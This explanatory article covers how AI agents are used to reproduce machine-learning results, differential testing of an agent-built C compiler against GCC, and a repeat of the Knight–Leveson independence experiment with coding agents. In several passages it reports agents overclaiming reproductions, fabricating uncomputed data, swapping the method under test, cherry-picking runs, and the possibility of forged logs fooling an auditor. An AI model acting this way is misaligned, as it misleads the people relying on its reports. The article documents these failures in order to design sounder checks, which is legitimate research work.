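Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each paper before any agent started. They picked the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's central claim. Most papers emphasise their largest model or their full set of tests, which can take far more computing than is needed to support the claim.

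One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a way to adapt models that connect images with text. It needs only the model's outputs, whereas ordinary training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. The target is 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite photographs, with 16 training examples per class and a small version of CLIP, a widely used image-text model. The paper reports a running time of 12.7 minutes on one graphics processor. To succeed, an agent has to run the experiment itself and get a result within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% of the target if the paper states none. For SharpZO, a 5% tolerance would accept any accuracy from 75.45% to 83.39%.

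Sixty-two of the 100 targets are single values like this one. In 21 others, the method only has to beat a baseline, and any margin counts. A method that scores 41% against a baseline's 40% passes, even if each was run once. Most of the remaining targets are thresholds that the result has to clear.

Agents received the paper, links to whatever the authors had released, and the target value, and had to work out the exact configuration from the paper. They had a computing budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia. The papers fall into three tiers according to what the authors released, and each agent tried each paper once.

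| Tier | Released by the authors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 | Qwen3.6-27B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run (34 papers) | Code, data and trained weights | 41% | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| Retrain (33) | Code and data | 27% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
| Reimplement (33) | Data only | 12% | 15% | 6% | 6% |

The best agent in each tier reproduced 41%, 27% and 15% of the papers. Across all agents and tiers, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Missing code lowered the success rate much more than missing weights did. The four agents averaged 23% in the Run tier and 22% in the Retrain tier, but only 10% where they had to write the method themselves.

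Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest agents available, leaving out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Three of the four models they tested have openly available weights, and the fourth, Muse Spark, is Meta's. The rates also don't measure only the agents' ability, since some published results may be wrong or depend on details that the paper omits. The RECLAIM paper cites an earlier effort in which human researchers reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

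### Why most attempts failed

The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the papers with 96-hour budgets, the agents used only 6.2% of the time available and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

The most common error, which occurred in 63 runs, was writing all or part of the method without checking any stage against the paper's numbers. In one of these runs, MiniMax's agent had to reach 65.9% accuracy with a new method that had no released code. It first built the standard baseline from the same paper and got 54.21%, while the paper reports 61.4%. This seven-point gap appeared before the agent added the new method, so the fault had to be in the data, the training, the evaluation or the paper. The agent noted both figures but kept building on its own baseline, and got no higher than 40.82%.

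Reproducing a known result first should prevent this mistake. The two stronger agents made it less often, accounting for 20 of the 63 cases, while the two weaker ones accounted for 43. But the stronger pair did not measure the wrong released model or dataset any less often, with 21 cases compared with 17 for the weaker pair. An agent that downloads a model with the right name may see no reason to check it.

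The agent ran the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs and in 160 of the 299 failed runs that the researchers could classify. Part of this difference is because the task is easier when a script exists. But successful agents that had to rebuild a component also tended to check it against a figure in the paper before they used computing time on it.

In another 76 runs, slightly more than the number of successes, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of the misses were the agent's fault. One agent scored 39% on a set of arithmetic problems instead of about 46%. The authors' file contained 200 problems, not the 300 mentioned in their paper. With a set of 200, the choice of problems alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 3.4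 points, so the shortfall could come from a fault, the different test set, bad luck or some mixture of these.

Separate attempts to reproduce the same paper can also produce different results. More than 1,200 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's post, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, they fully reproduced 266, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

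### Grading from the logs

The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions but got credit for 73. MiniMax's agent claimed 43 and got credit for 10, while DeepSeek's claimed 19 and got credit for 27.

Checking every attempt by hand would take a lot of expert time, so Salunkhe and colleagues gave the job to Claude Sonnet 5. The model treats every number in the agent's report as unproven. It looks for the command that produced the number, confirms that the program ran on the right data and settings, and searches the code for hardcoded values. It can also recalculate a score from saved outputs. It then grades the run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. If it finds that a number was invented or copied, the grading program sets the score to zero.

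The auditor has to check the method as well as the number, as one case shows. A paper without released code reports 79.01% accuracy for a compressed image classifier trained with an unusual optimiser. The classifier barely learned with the agent's version of that optimiser, so the agent switched to a standard one, got 89.26% and declared success. The auditor disqualified the run because the agent had replaced the method that the paper was about.

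Three people also graded the 396 runs that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their verdicts, the auditor's passes had an F1 of 0.82. The paper reports neither precision nor recall, so the errors could range from about 32 missed passes, with all 73 of the auditor's passes correct, to no missed passes and about 22 false ones among the 73. Only one person graded each run, so the paper can't show how often human graders would have disagreed.

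The auditor never reruns an experiment. It relies on logs in a folder that the agent can edit, and no safeguard would detect a change, so an agent that forged its logs consistently could pass the audit. The auditor also can't detect an error in the original paper if the agent reproduces that error faithfully.

The auditor may also be too strict. DeepSeek's agent evaluated a released object-detection model and got exactly the paper's score of 46.3. The paper's scoring program had run out of memory, so the agent wrote a replacement and confirmed that it gave identical results on 3,000 images. The auditor failed the run because the target described training the model, not just evaluating it. That decision is debatable, since the benchmark's instructions are to evaluate a released model, without retraining it, when the headline number comes from that evaluation.

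Excluding grading, an attempt cost $12.21 on average and a confirmed reproduction cost $66, much less than having agents rebuild a whole program. The $66 includes failed attempts, so it is roughly what a laboratory would pay per usable set-up if it relied on these agents and discarded every attempt that did not match the published result.

### Rerunning the work and hiding the answer

The difficulty of reproduction depends heavily on how much of the original work the agent receives. CORE-Bench (2024) is at the easy end. The agent gets a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the output. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using the benchmark's own agent program, GPT-5 answered correctly for 26.7% of 45 papers and the older GPT-4.1 did so for 33.3%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent scored 100% on a corrected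 version and the next four scored 97.4%.

The corrections came from reading the agents' logs. Some tasks contained errors or shortcuts that had gone unnoticed because earlier agents never reached them. CORE-Bench also takes its papers from a service that hosts runnable code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this favours projects that already reproduce. So a strong agent with working code can probably complete the first step easily, but this is weak evidence about papers whose code is broken or missing.

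PaperBench (2025) instead withheld the code and asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model graded them on detailed criteria that the papers' authors had helped to write. PRBench (2026) did something similar for physics. Its best agent scored 34% overall, and no agent reproduced a paper completely. Some agents produced plausible-looking data that they had never computed.

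*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with that problem by rerunning everything. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, and most require specialist simulation software. An agent submits a package that has to regenerate its results. The evaluators delete the agent's earlier outputs, run the package in a fresh copy of the environment without internet access, and grade only the new outputs, so forged logs don't help. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol supported by automatic checks, applies hidden criteria and tolerances, typically about 38 per task.

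The agents here included some of the strongest available, but complete reproductions were still rare. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring above 90% on 13 tasks (14%). On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents scored above 90%. GPT-6 Astra earned 73% of the marks for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but only 53% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. These figures can't be compared directly with RECLAIM's because the fields, tasks and pass marks differ, but they make it unlikely that RECLAIM's low rates come only from its choice of models.

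Most of the effort goes into building the tasks. Experts with doctoral-level training wrote a working solution for each one, tested the grading on good and bad attempts, and had two colleagues review it. This took over 1,000 hours, or about ten hours per task. Spread over the study's 930 attempts, that is a little over an hour per attempt, but a laboratory that built such a task to check a single set-up would need the full ten hours.

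An agent can still aim for a number it has read, even if its code is rerun. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) therefore had agents recreate figures that the researchers had blacked out of the papers. Their collection, Replica, has 310 of these tasks, each covering one figure. This is only a partial barrier, because the papers are well known and the agents had internet access.

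Agents had an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor, so many had to shrink the experiment, and there was often no exact number to match. Instead, a language model judged the attempts by comparing each result with the original figure, and it could also inspect and rerun the code. Several agents took shortcuts that a comparison of the figures alone might miss. For example, one paper shows that a game-playing agent can learn skills and transfer them to new tasks, but Claude's best attempt gave the agent a ready-made library of skills.

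The judge is much less reliable than a numerical comparison. When it and a human expert ranked the same attempts, they put about 60% of pairs in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.19). Two human experts agreed on about 65% (a correlation of 0.30), and chance would give 50%. Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one, so agreement may be better on ordinary tasks. Still, a known result that comes down to a number is a better choice for a cheap check.

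### Choosing the result, the tolerance and the number of runs

A standard tolerance of 5% can be too wide to test a paper's claim. One RECLAIM paper reports that a change to a language model lowers its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. A 5% tolerance around 25.76 runs from 24.47 to 27.05, which includes the result without the change.

The released code for this paper had a naming error that left the change switched off. DeepSeek's agent found and fixed this by comparing the code with an older copy. It then got 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. Both are within the tolerance, so the agent would probably have hit the target even without noticing the error. The improvement in its single pair of runs was 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper, but the auditor still counted the result as reproduced.

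The size of a percentage tolerance also depends on which metric a paper reports. A 5% tolerance on SharpZO's accuracy of 79.42% is about 4 percentage points. If the paper had reported the error rate of 20.58% instead, the same tolerance would be about 1 point.

A better procedure is to set the tolerance according to the faults that matter:

1. Choose a cheap published result that uses the same data, metric and training code as the planned experiment. It should be an average over several runs with a stated spread.
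2. Reproduce the paper's baseline as well as its method, and compare the difference between them with the published difference.
3. Decide on the smallest fault worth catching, in points. It should be no larger than the effect that the new experiment is looking for.
4. Set the tolerance to half that size, so that the limit lies midway between a sound set-up and a faulty one.
5. Calculate how many runs this requires, fix the number in advance and use the average of all of them.

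The last step is necessary because training involves chance. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the data, give different scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the published figure is an average of k runs and the agent averages n runs, then the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

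σ × √(1/n + 1/k)

Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy as an average of five runs, single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a fault in the agent's set-up would cost 4 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the check makes these errors:

| Tolerance | Agent's runs | Sound set-up fails (false alarm) | Faulty set-up passes (false pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 points (5%) | 1 | 1.5% | 50% |
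| ±4 points (5%) | 5 | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| ±2 points | 1 | 22% | 11% |
| ±2 points | 5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |

With the wide tolerance, half of the faulty set-ups pass however many runs the agent does, because the average faulty score lies exactly on the limit. With the narrow tolerance, a single run produces too many false alarms, but four runs are enough to keep both error rates below 5%. If 30% of set-ups have this fault, 18% of those that pass the check in the first row are faulty, compared with less than 1% in the last row.

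The number of runs behind the published figure matters just as much. If the paper's 80% came from a single run, an agent using the narrow tolerance would get false alarms in 18% of cases and false passes in 9%, even with unlimited runs of its own. This is a good reason to prefer a less prominent result from five runs to a headline result from one.

The extra runs are affordable when the experiment is small. At RECLAIM's price of $2 an hour, four runs of the SharpZO experiment would cost less than a dollar, while four runs of a 96-hour experiment would cost $768.

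The agent must not choose which runs to count. In the example, a faulty set-up passes the narrow check 11% of the time with one run. If the agent can run it ten times and report the run closest to the published figure, the pass rate rises to about 60%. Agents in the weak-to-strong experiments and in Epoch AI's test repeated runs this way to get better scores, so whoever checks the result should count the runs in the logs.

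## Comparing two implementations: Claude's C compiler against GCC

Most new code has no published result for an agent to reproduce and no record of the correct output. A second program that does the same job can supply that output. Software testers have used this method for decades, especially on compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run.

### Looking only at disagreements

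In the 1990s William McKeeman tested C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) calls evaluating the result of a test the "ugliest problem in testing". A computer can write millions of random C programs, but somebody has to know what each one should print. Working that out by hand would mean following the same tedious steps as the machine. Even at one minute per program, which is far too little, 200,000 programs would take over 3,300 hours.

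McKeeman's team compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared what they printed. If all the outputs matched, the system discarded the test without anyone looking at it. If one differed, there was probably a bug for a person to investigate. Usable compilers seldom disagree, so computers do most of the work of designing and judging tests that people would otherwise have to do.

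A disagreement doesn't show which compiler is wrong. Most of the bugs McKeeman's team found were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own. With three or more compilers, a majority vote usually identifies the faulty one, although separately written programs sometimes share an error. Two correct compilers can also disagree, because the C standard leaves some choices open.

The quality of the test programs matters too. McKeeman ranks them on seven levels. The bottom level is strings of random characters, which rarely get past the first stage of a compiler, which splits the text into words and symbols. The top level is valid programs that print their variables before they finish, so that an error deep in a calculation shows up in the output.

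### Sixteen agents and the Linux kernel

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes a much larger use of a reference compiler. Over two weeks, 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents without internet access wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000 in model use. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

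The agents could easily divide up the test suites, since each could take a different failing test. Compiling the kernel was one big job, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work, and 16 agents got no further than one. It is also hard to tell from a kernel that fails to start which source file the compiler compiled incorrectly.

Carlini solved both problems with GCC, an established open-source compiler that can build the whole kernel correctly. The procedure works as follows:

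1. A test program picks a small random share of the kernel's files for the new compiler and has GCC compile the rest.
2. It joins all the compiled files into one kernel and runs it.
3. If the kernel works, the new compiler handled its share well enough, and the test program can pick another share.
4. If the kernel fails, the test program recompiles some of the suspect files with GCC and tries again. If the kernel now works, the fault is in the files that changed hands. Otherwise at least one bad file is still among the rest.
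5. This continues until few enough files remain for an agent to find the bug in the compiler.

If one file in 64 is miscompiled and each attempt halves the number of suspect files, six attempts are enough to find it. Choosing files at random lets the agents work in parallel. Suppose the new compiler miscompiles 20 of 1,000 files. A random share of 50 files then contains one bad file on average, and two agents with different shares will probably be working on different bugs.

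Some pairs of files failed when Claude's compiler compiled both, but worked when GCC compiled either one. This could happen if, for example, one file passes a small number in a large storage slot and leaves junk in the unused part, and the other file wrongly reads the whole slot. Compiling either file with GCC would hide the mistake, because GCC would either clear the junk or ignore it. Carlini used delta debugging to find such pairs. This is an automated search that keeps removing parts of a failing combination as long as it still fails.

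This set-up saves a lot of searching, but it only tests whether the kernel runs, so it misses any miscompiled file that doesn't stop the kernel from working. The method also took human work to build. Carlini put most of his effort on the project into the tests and the agents' environment, and says the check must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

### Random programs against the finished compiler

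Claude's C compiler builds Linux and passes 99% of its tests, but it still mistranslates some programs without warning. Someone tested it on random programs from two generators, Csmith and YARPGen, and posted the results on the project's GitHub page. The compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Because the samples are small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 8% to 22% for Csmith and 2% to 11% for YARPGen. The agents had worked against the test suites for much of the project, whereas these programs were new.

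John Regehr, whose research group wrote both generators, then tried to find out how wrong the compiler was. YARPGen and the compiler ran in a loop until the compiler mistranslated a program (Regehr, 2026). A tool shortened that program to a few lines, and Regehr gave the short version to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to fix the compiler and add a test for the bug. Codex's only guidance was these short programs and two good compilers, GCC and LLVM, to compare with.

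Fixing bugs one at a time mattered because a random tester keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. At the original failure rate of 5%, 200,000 YARPGen programs run overnight would have produced about 10,000 failures, and Regehr's work suggests that about a dozen bugs would have caused nearly all of them.

After 11 fixes, two overnight runs, one of about 200,000 YARPGen programs and one of about 200,000 Csmith programs, found no mistranslations. The Csmith result is more convincing because all 11 fixes came from YARPGen programs. If Codex had only patched the examples it was given, the Csmith programs should have kept exposing failures. With no failures in 200,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that the compiler now mistranslates fewer than 1.5 in 100,000 Csmith programs.

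Csmith generates test programs without computing their expected output, so the tester has to compare the results from different compilers. YARPGen computes the expected value as it writes the program, which amounts to a small second implementation of C's rules.

Regehr doesn't program in Rust, didn't try to understand the compiler's code, and doesn't know whether the fixes are good, only that they seem to work. Reading all 100,000 lines at, say, 200 an hour would have taken 500 hours. Regehr's work was to set up the loop, pass on short programs and notice when something looked odd. Long experience with compiler bugs was part of why this went quickly.

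Agreement on random programs is useful evidence even for code that has been proved correct. In an earlier test, Regehr ran a million random programs through CompCert, a C compiler mathematically proved to preserve a program's meaning, and compared the results with those of GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler. The only wrong translation came from GCC. A proof like CompCert's depends on correct descriptions of C and the processor, and the random programs tested those descriptions too.

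### Shortening a failing program

Random programs are long and almost unreadable. McKeeman's were 500 or 600 lines long, and an automatic reducer typically cut them to a few lines. It would delete a statement, replace a constant with 1 or remove an "if", then run the comparison again. It kept the change if the failure was still there and undid it if not. A single reduction could take 10,000 compilations or more, but it saved a person from analysing the original program.

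One of Regehr's reduced programs is ten lines long, and the important one is

`b = a / (long)3;`

Here `a` is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can't be negative, with the value 3,357,492,005. `b` is a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. A correct compiler handles the line like this:

1. Writing `(long)3` makes the 3 a signed 64-bit number, so C's rules widen `a` to 64 bits as well, without changing its value.
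2. The division gives 1,119,164,001, and the remainder is dropped.
3. This fits into `b`.
4. The rest of the program combines `b` with a variable that is zero, which leaves the value as it was, and prints 1119164001.

`a` is too big for a signed 32-bit integer. A compiler that treated the same 32 bits as signed would get −937,475,291. Dividing that by 3 would give −312,491,763, and the program would print 18446744073397059853. According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs involved this kind of error in width or sign. In one, a shortcut for dividing by constants treated large unsigned numbers as if they fit in the signed range. Regehr compares the bugs to the mistakes of someone who wrote a C compiler without reading the standard carefully.

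Anyone with a calculator can check the short program in a minute. But the reducer can also turn a real bug into a false one. The C standard does not define the result of some operations, such as reading a variable that was never set, so a compiler may handle them in any way. Suppose the reducer deletes the line that gives a variable its value. The two compiled programs may then print whatever was in memory. If their outputs still differ, the reducer keeps the deletion, and the reduced program looks like evidence of a bug even though neither compiler has mishandled it.

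Regehr once gave Codex a poorly reduced program with such undefined behaviour, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix it. Regehr easily noticed this and discarded the work. Someone who knew C less well might have kept it, so this check still depends on a person who can tell a real disagreement from a meaningless one.

As a partial remedy, McKeeman's system rebuilt the test whenever two compilers disagreed, adding a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if any operation broke the rules. Generators can also avoid undefined behaviour from the start. Regehr and Livinskii explain in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* that random comparisons hardly work without this guarantee, because compilers exploit undefined behaviour in different ways.

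### What the generators never exercise

Csmith provides the guarantee by wrapping all its arithmetic in safety checks. As Regehr acknowledges, this limits the programs it can generate. If a compiler has an optimization that applies only to unchecked arithmetic, Csmith will never test it. In its original form, Csmith also generated no strings or recursive functions.

A long run without failures can therefore mean that the generator has already found all the bugs it can. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that other techniques found many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding any. Regehr tested the Claude compiler with the first version of YARPGen. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr) reports that a later version, built to test how compilers speed up loops, found 122 bugs in other compilers.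 Regehr has no doubt that the Claude compiler has more bugs in the parts of C that the two generators leave out.

An agent that reads the code may find some of these. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a trial with 21 known bugs from four open-source programs. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code and had to produce inputs that triggered each bug. The grader ran every input on the faulty and repaired versions and counted the bug as found if the outputs differed, so nobody had to judge the model's explanations. Without hints, an agent reviewing the code found 11 of the bugs, and AI-assisted fuzzing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, found none. The fuzzers had no repaired version to compare with during their search, which made their task harder than that of Regehr's generators. Still, the result suggests that code review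 by an agent would be a sensible addition to random testing.

### The price of a second implementation

Carlini and Regehr could use GCC for free because it already existed. Most research code has no second implementation to compare against, so somebody has to write one. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives an idea of how much it costs to have AI agents do this.

In each of its 25 tasks, an agent has to rebuild an existing program. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original as often as it likes, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden from the agent. Epoch AI scores the new program on a separate machine without the original, so the new program can't pass by calling it.

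Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing an unusual case in a command that edits dates. At that price, about 1.5 cents per original line, a second version of a 2,000-line experiment would cost around $30.

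Reimplementing larger programs costs more and often fails. One run on one of the biggest tasks took 19 days and $2,600. At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, the best model solved 56% of the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A reader objected in a comment below that newsletter that most of the target programs are collections of small standard functions, which suit language models. Much experiment code also consists of such functions, but code for a new training method does not.

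The programs are also open source, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they may have memorised. Memory therefore can't explain all the successes, but it may have helped.

Memorisation has a second drawback for checking results. A model that recalls the original program will repeat its mistakes, so the two versions will agree even where both are wrong. MirrorCode even requires this copying, since the agent's program must match whatever the original prints, including any errors in gotree's calculations. An agent checking an experiment has to work from the description alone, without the first program's output. It has less information than a MirrorCode agent, so $251 for 16,000 lines is probably an optimistic estimate for such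 a check.

### When the program is an experiment

Comparing compilers is fairly simple because a valid test program has one right output, and it should produce that output every time if the compiler is correct. The scores of a machine-learning experiment vary with the random seed, and giving both implementations the same seed doesn't help much, since different software generates different random numbers from it.

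Wayne (2026), in *NYC, New Webinar, Differential Testing*, points out that a single disagreement between two nondeterministic programs proves nothing. Checking that both can produce the same set of results isn't enough either. If an AI translates a program that flips a fair coin and the new coin is biased, both versions still give heads and tails, so the tester has to compare how often each result occurs.

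Rounding causes smaller differences. Computers store most numbers in training to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first, because rounding drops the 1, and to 1 if it subtracts first. Two correct programs that add up the same long list in different orders will disagree in the last few digits. McKeeman dealt with this by printing only a few significant digits.

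Training needs a more careful tolerance, because rounding errors grow as they pass through the layers of a model. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures this growth by running a trusted single-processor program twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error, and recording how far each intermediate result moves. It then runs the program being tested, which spreads the same training over many processors. Any intermediate result that differs from the trusted program's by much more than the recorded amount points to a bug. This method exposed 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used program for training large models. TTrace needs only one step of training. The usual check is to watch the training loss (the model's prediction error), which for one of the bugs took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% from the correct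 curve.

### Comparing an experiment part by part

Most parts of two implementations of an experiment can be compared without completing a training run. Suppose two agents independently write code for the same small study from a one-page description. Each agent's code trains a model to recognise sycophantic chatbot replies, using 800 labelled replies for training and 200 for testing.

| Part | What both versions get | How closely they should agree |
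|---|---|---|
| Data loading | The same files | Exactly: the same replies in each set, split into the same tokens |
| Metric | The same saved list of predictions | Exactly |
| Loss on a fixed batch | The same weights and the same eight replies, with random features off | Apart from rounding |
| One training step | The same weights, batch and saved random draws | Within a measured tolerance |
| Final accuracy | Their own random seeds | Only on average, over many runs |

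An exact comparison can reveal that a metric was described ambiguously. Suppose 160 of the test replies are honest and 40 are sycophantic, and the saved predictions are right for 152 of the honest replies and 20 of the sycophantic ones. One program divides 172 by 200 and reports an accuracy of 86%. The other averages the two groups' rates, 95% and 50%, and reports 72.5%. Neither program has a bug. They differ because the description said only "accuracy". The lower figure gives a much better idea of how often the model misses sycophancy.

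Comparing the loss on a fixed batch can expose a similar ambiguity. If a reply of 10 tokens has a loss of 2 per token and a reply of 90 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, the average over tokens is 1.1 and the average over replies is 1.5. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so the two programs must be computing the loss differently.

Comparing final accuracy is a much less sensitive check. If single runs vary as much as in the earlier reproduction example, each version would need about 35 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a fault that lowers accuracy by one point.

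*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) made this sort of comparison for a complete training run. Tran and Dang fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch, the usual software, and once with numbat, their own framework, which shares no code with it. Comparing implementations exposed 17 faults. Two errors in the arithmetic and in the placement of the added weights changed the loss on unseen text by only 0.0003. The most damaging fault was in the chat template, the layout and markers that mark where the user's text ends and the model's begins. One version used a generic template instead of Qwen's, which raised the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much, while every training metric looked healthy.

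Comparing the exact tokens revealed the wrong template, which comparing the loss of the untrained models had not. This is only one case, and the researchers reconstructed from their development records which check had exposed which fault. *torchtest2* (2026), which introduces automatic checks for neural networks, similarly reports that most of the bugs in two collections of real silent bugs were outside the model. Anyone with time for only one comparison should probably compare the data.

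After Tran and Dang corrected the faults, the two untrained models had the same loss to six decimal places. During training, the losses differed by 0.134% on average over 42 measurements. Tran and Dang never repeated the training with other seeds in the same software, so nobody knows whether this difference is smaller than ordinary random variation. The second run also used about as much computing as the first, whereas checking the untrained loss takes minutes and checking the tokens requires only a handful of examples.

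Tran and Dang avoided many disagreements by fixing nearly every setting in a shared file, from the learning rate to the composition of each batch. This makes faults easier to see, but it also makes both versions depend on the same decisions. If the description of the persona experiment had included the agent's word list, two careful programmers would have produced the same verbosity scores whether or not the list measures verbosity. If they had been told only to measure verbosity, one might have counted listed words and the other the length of the answers. An expert would have needed longer to resolve that disagreement than a coding error, but the reviewers' main objection would have come up before anyone wrote the paper.

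## Whether independent versions fail independently: the Knight–Leveson experiment repeated

Even with a good description, two programmers may both get the same difficult step wrong, and their programs will then give the same wrong answer.

The value of agreement between two programs depends on how often both fail on the same input. Suppose each program is wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely, both are wrong on 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of inputs. An output they agree on is then about a hundred times less likely to be wrong than the output of either program alone. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both are wrong on 1%, and an output they agree on is just as likely to be wrong as the output of either program alone.

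Engineers have argued about whether independently written programs fail independently since 1978, when N-version programming was first proposed for systems that must not fail. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter selects the majority output. Some engineers also wanted to use the versions for differential testing. Both uses depend on the versions rarely making the same mistake.

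### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program that reads up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and outputs 241 true-or-false values, one of which is the launch decision.

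Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a new set for each program, because using the same set for all of them would have filtered out the mistakes they shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference implementation that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of the 241 values it produced was wrong.

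The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. On average, a program failed on 702 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

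About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so the answers differed in borderline cases. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The shared faults always involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought the shared faults arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others. They didn't blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

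Differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written programs fail together, as a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is greater than zero whenever some inputs are harder than others. If 2% of inputs are so hard that half of all programmers get each one wrong, and everyone gets the rest right, each version fails on 1% of inputs on average. But two versions written separately fail together on 0.5% of inputs, fifty times the 0.01% that independence predicts.

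### Sixty-nine coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They combined five agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Every agent received the 1986 specification word for word, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers.

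Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test of 200 random cases. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The researchers wrote the oracle in Python and checked it with 82 unit tests covering the known boundary cases of all 15 conditions. They ran the 48 versions on the same million inputs and counted failures as Knight and Leveson had.

Both studies calculate the expected number of shared failures in the same way. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which version i fails, N the number of versions and T the number of inputs. If failures are independent, then on any one input

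P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N) is the probability that no version fails,

P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ) is the probability that exactly one fails, and

T × (1 − P₀ − P₁) is the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail.

For two versions that each fail on 1% of inputs, P₀ is 0.9801 and P₁ is 0.0198. That leaves 0.0001 as the probability that both fail, as in the opening example. For the 48 versions, the formula gives 115.36 inputs on which at least two fail. The actual number was 429, which is far too many to be due to chance.

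The agents' versions failed together in 429 cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected by chance. The ratio for the students was about ten, but the agents' lower ratio doesn't show that they were more independent, because one version raised the expected number. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 put together, so it would often fail alongside others by chance. Without it, the expected number falls to about 30, while the actual number stays at 429.

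### One mistake in 18 programs

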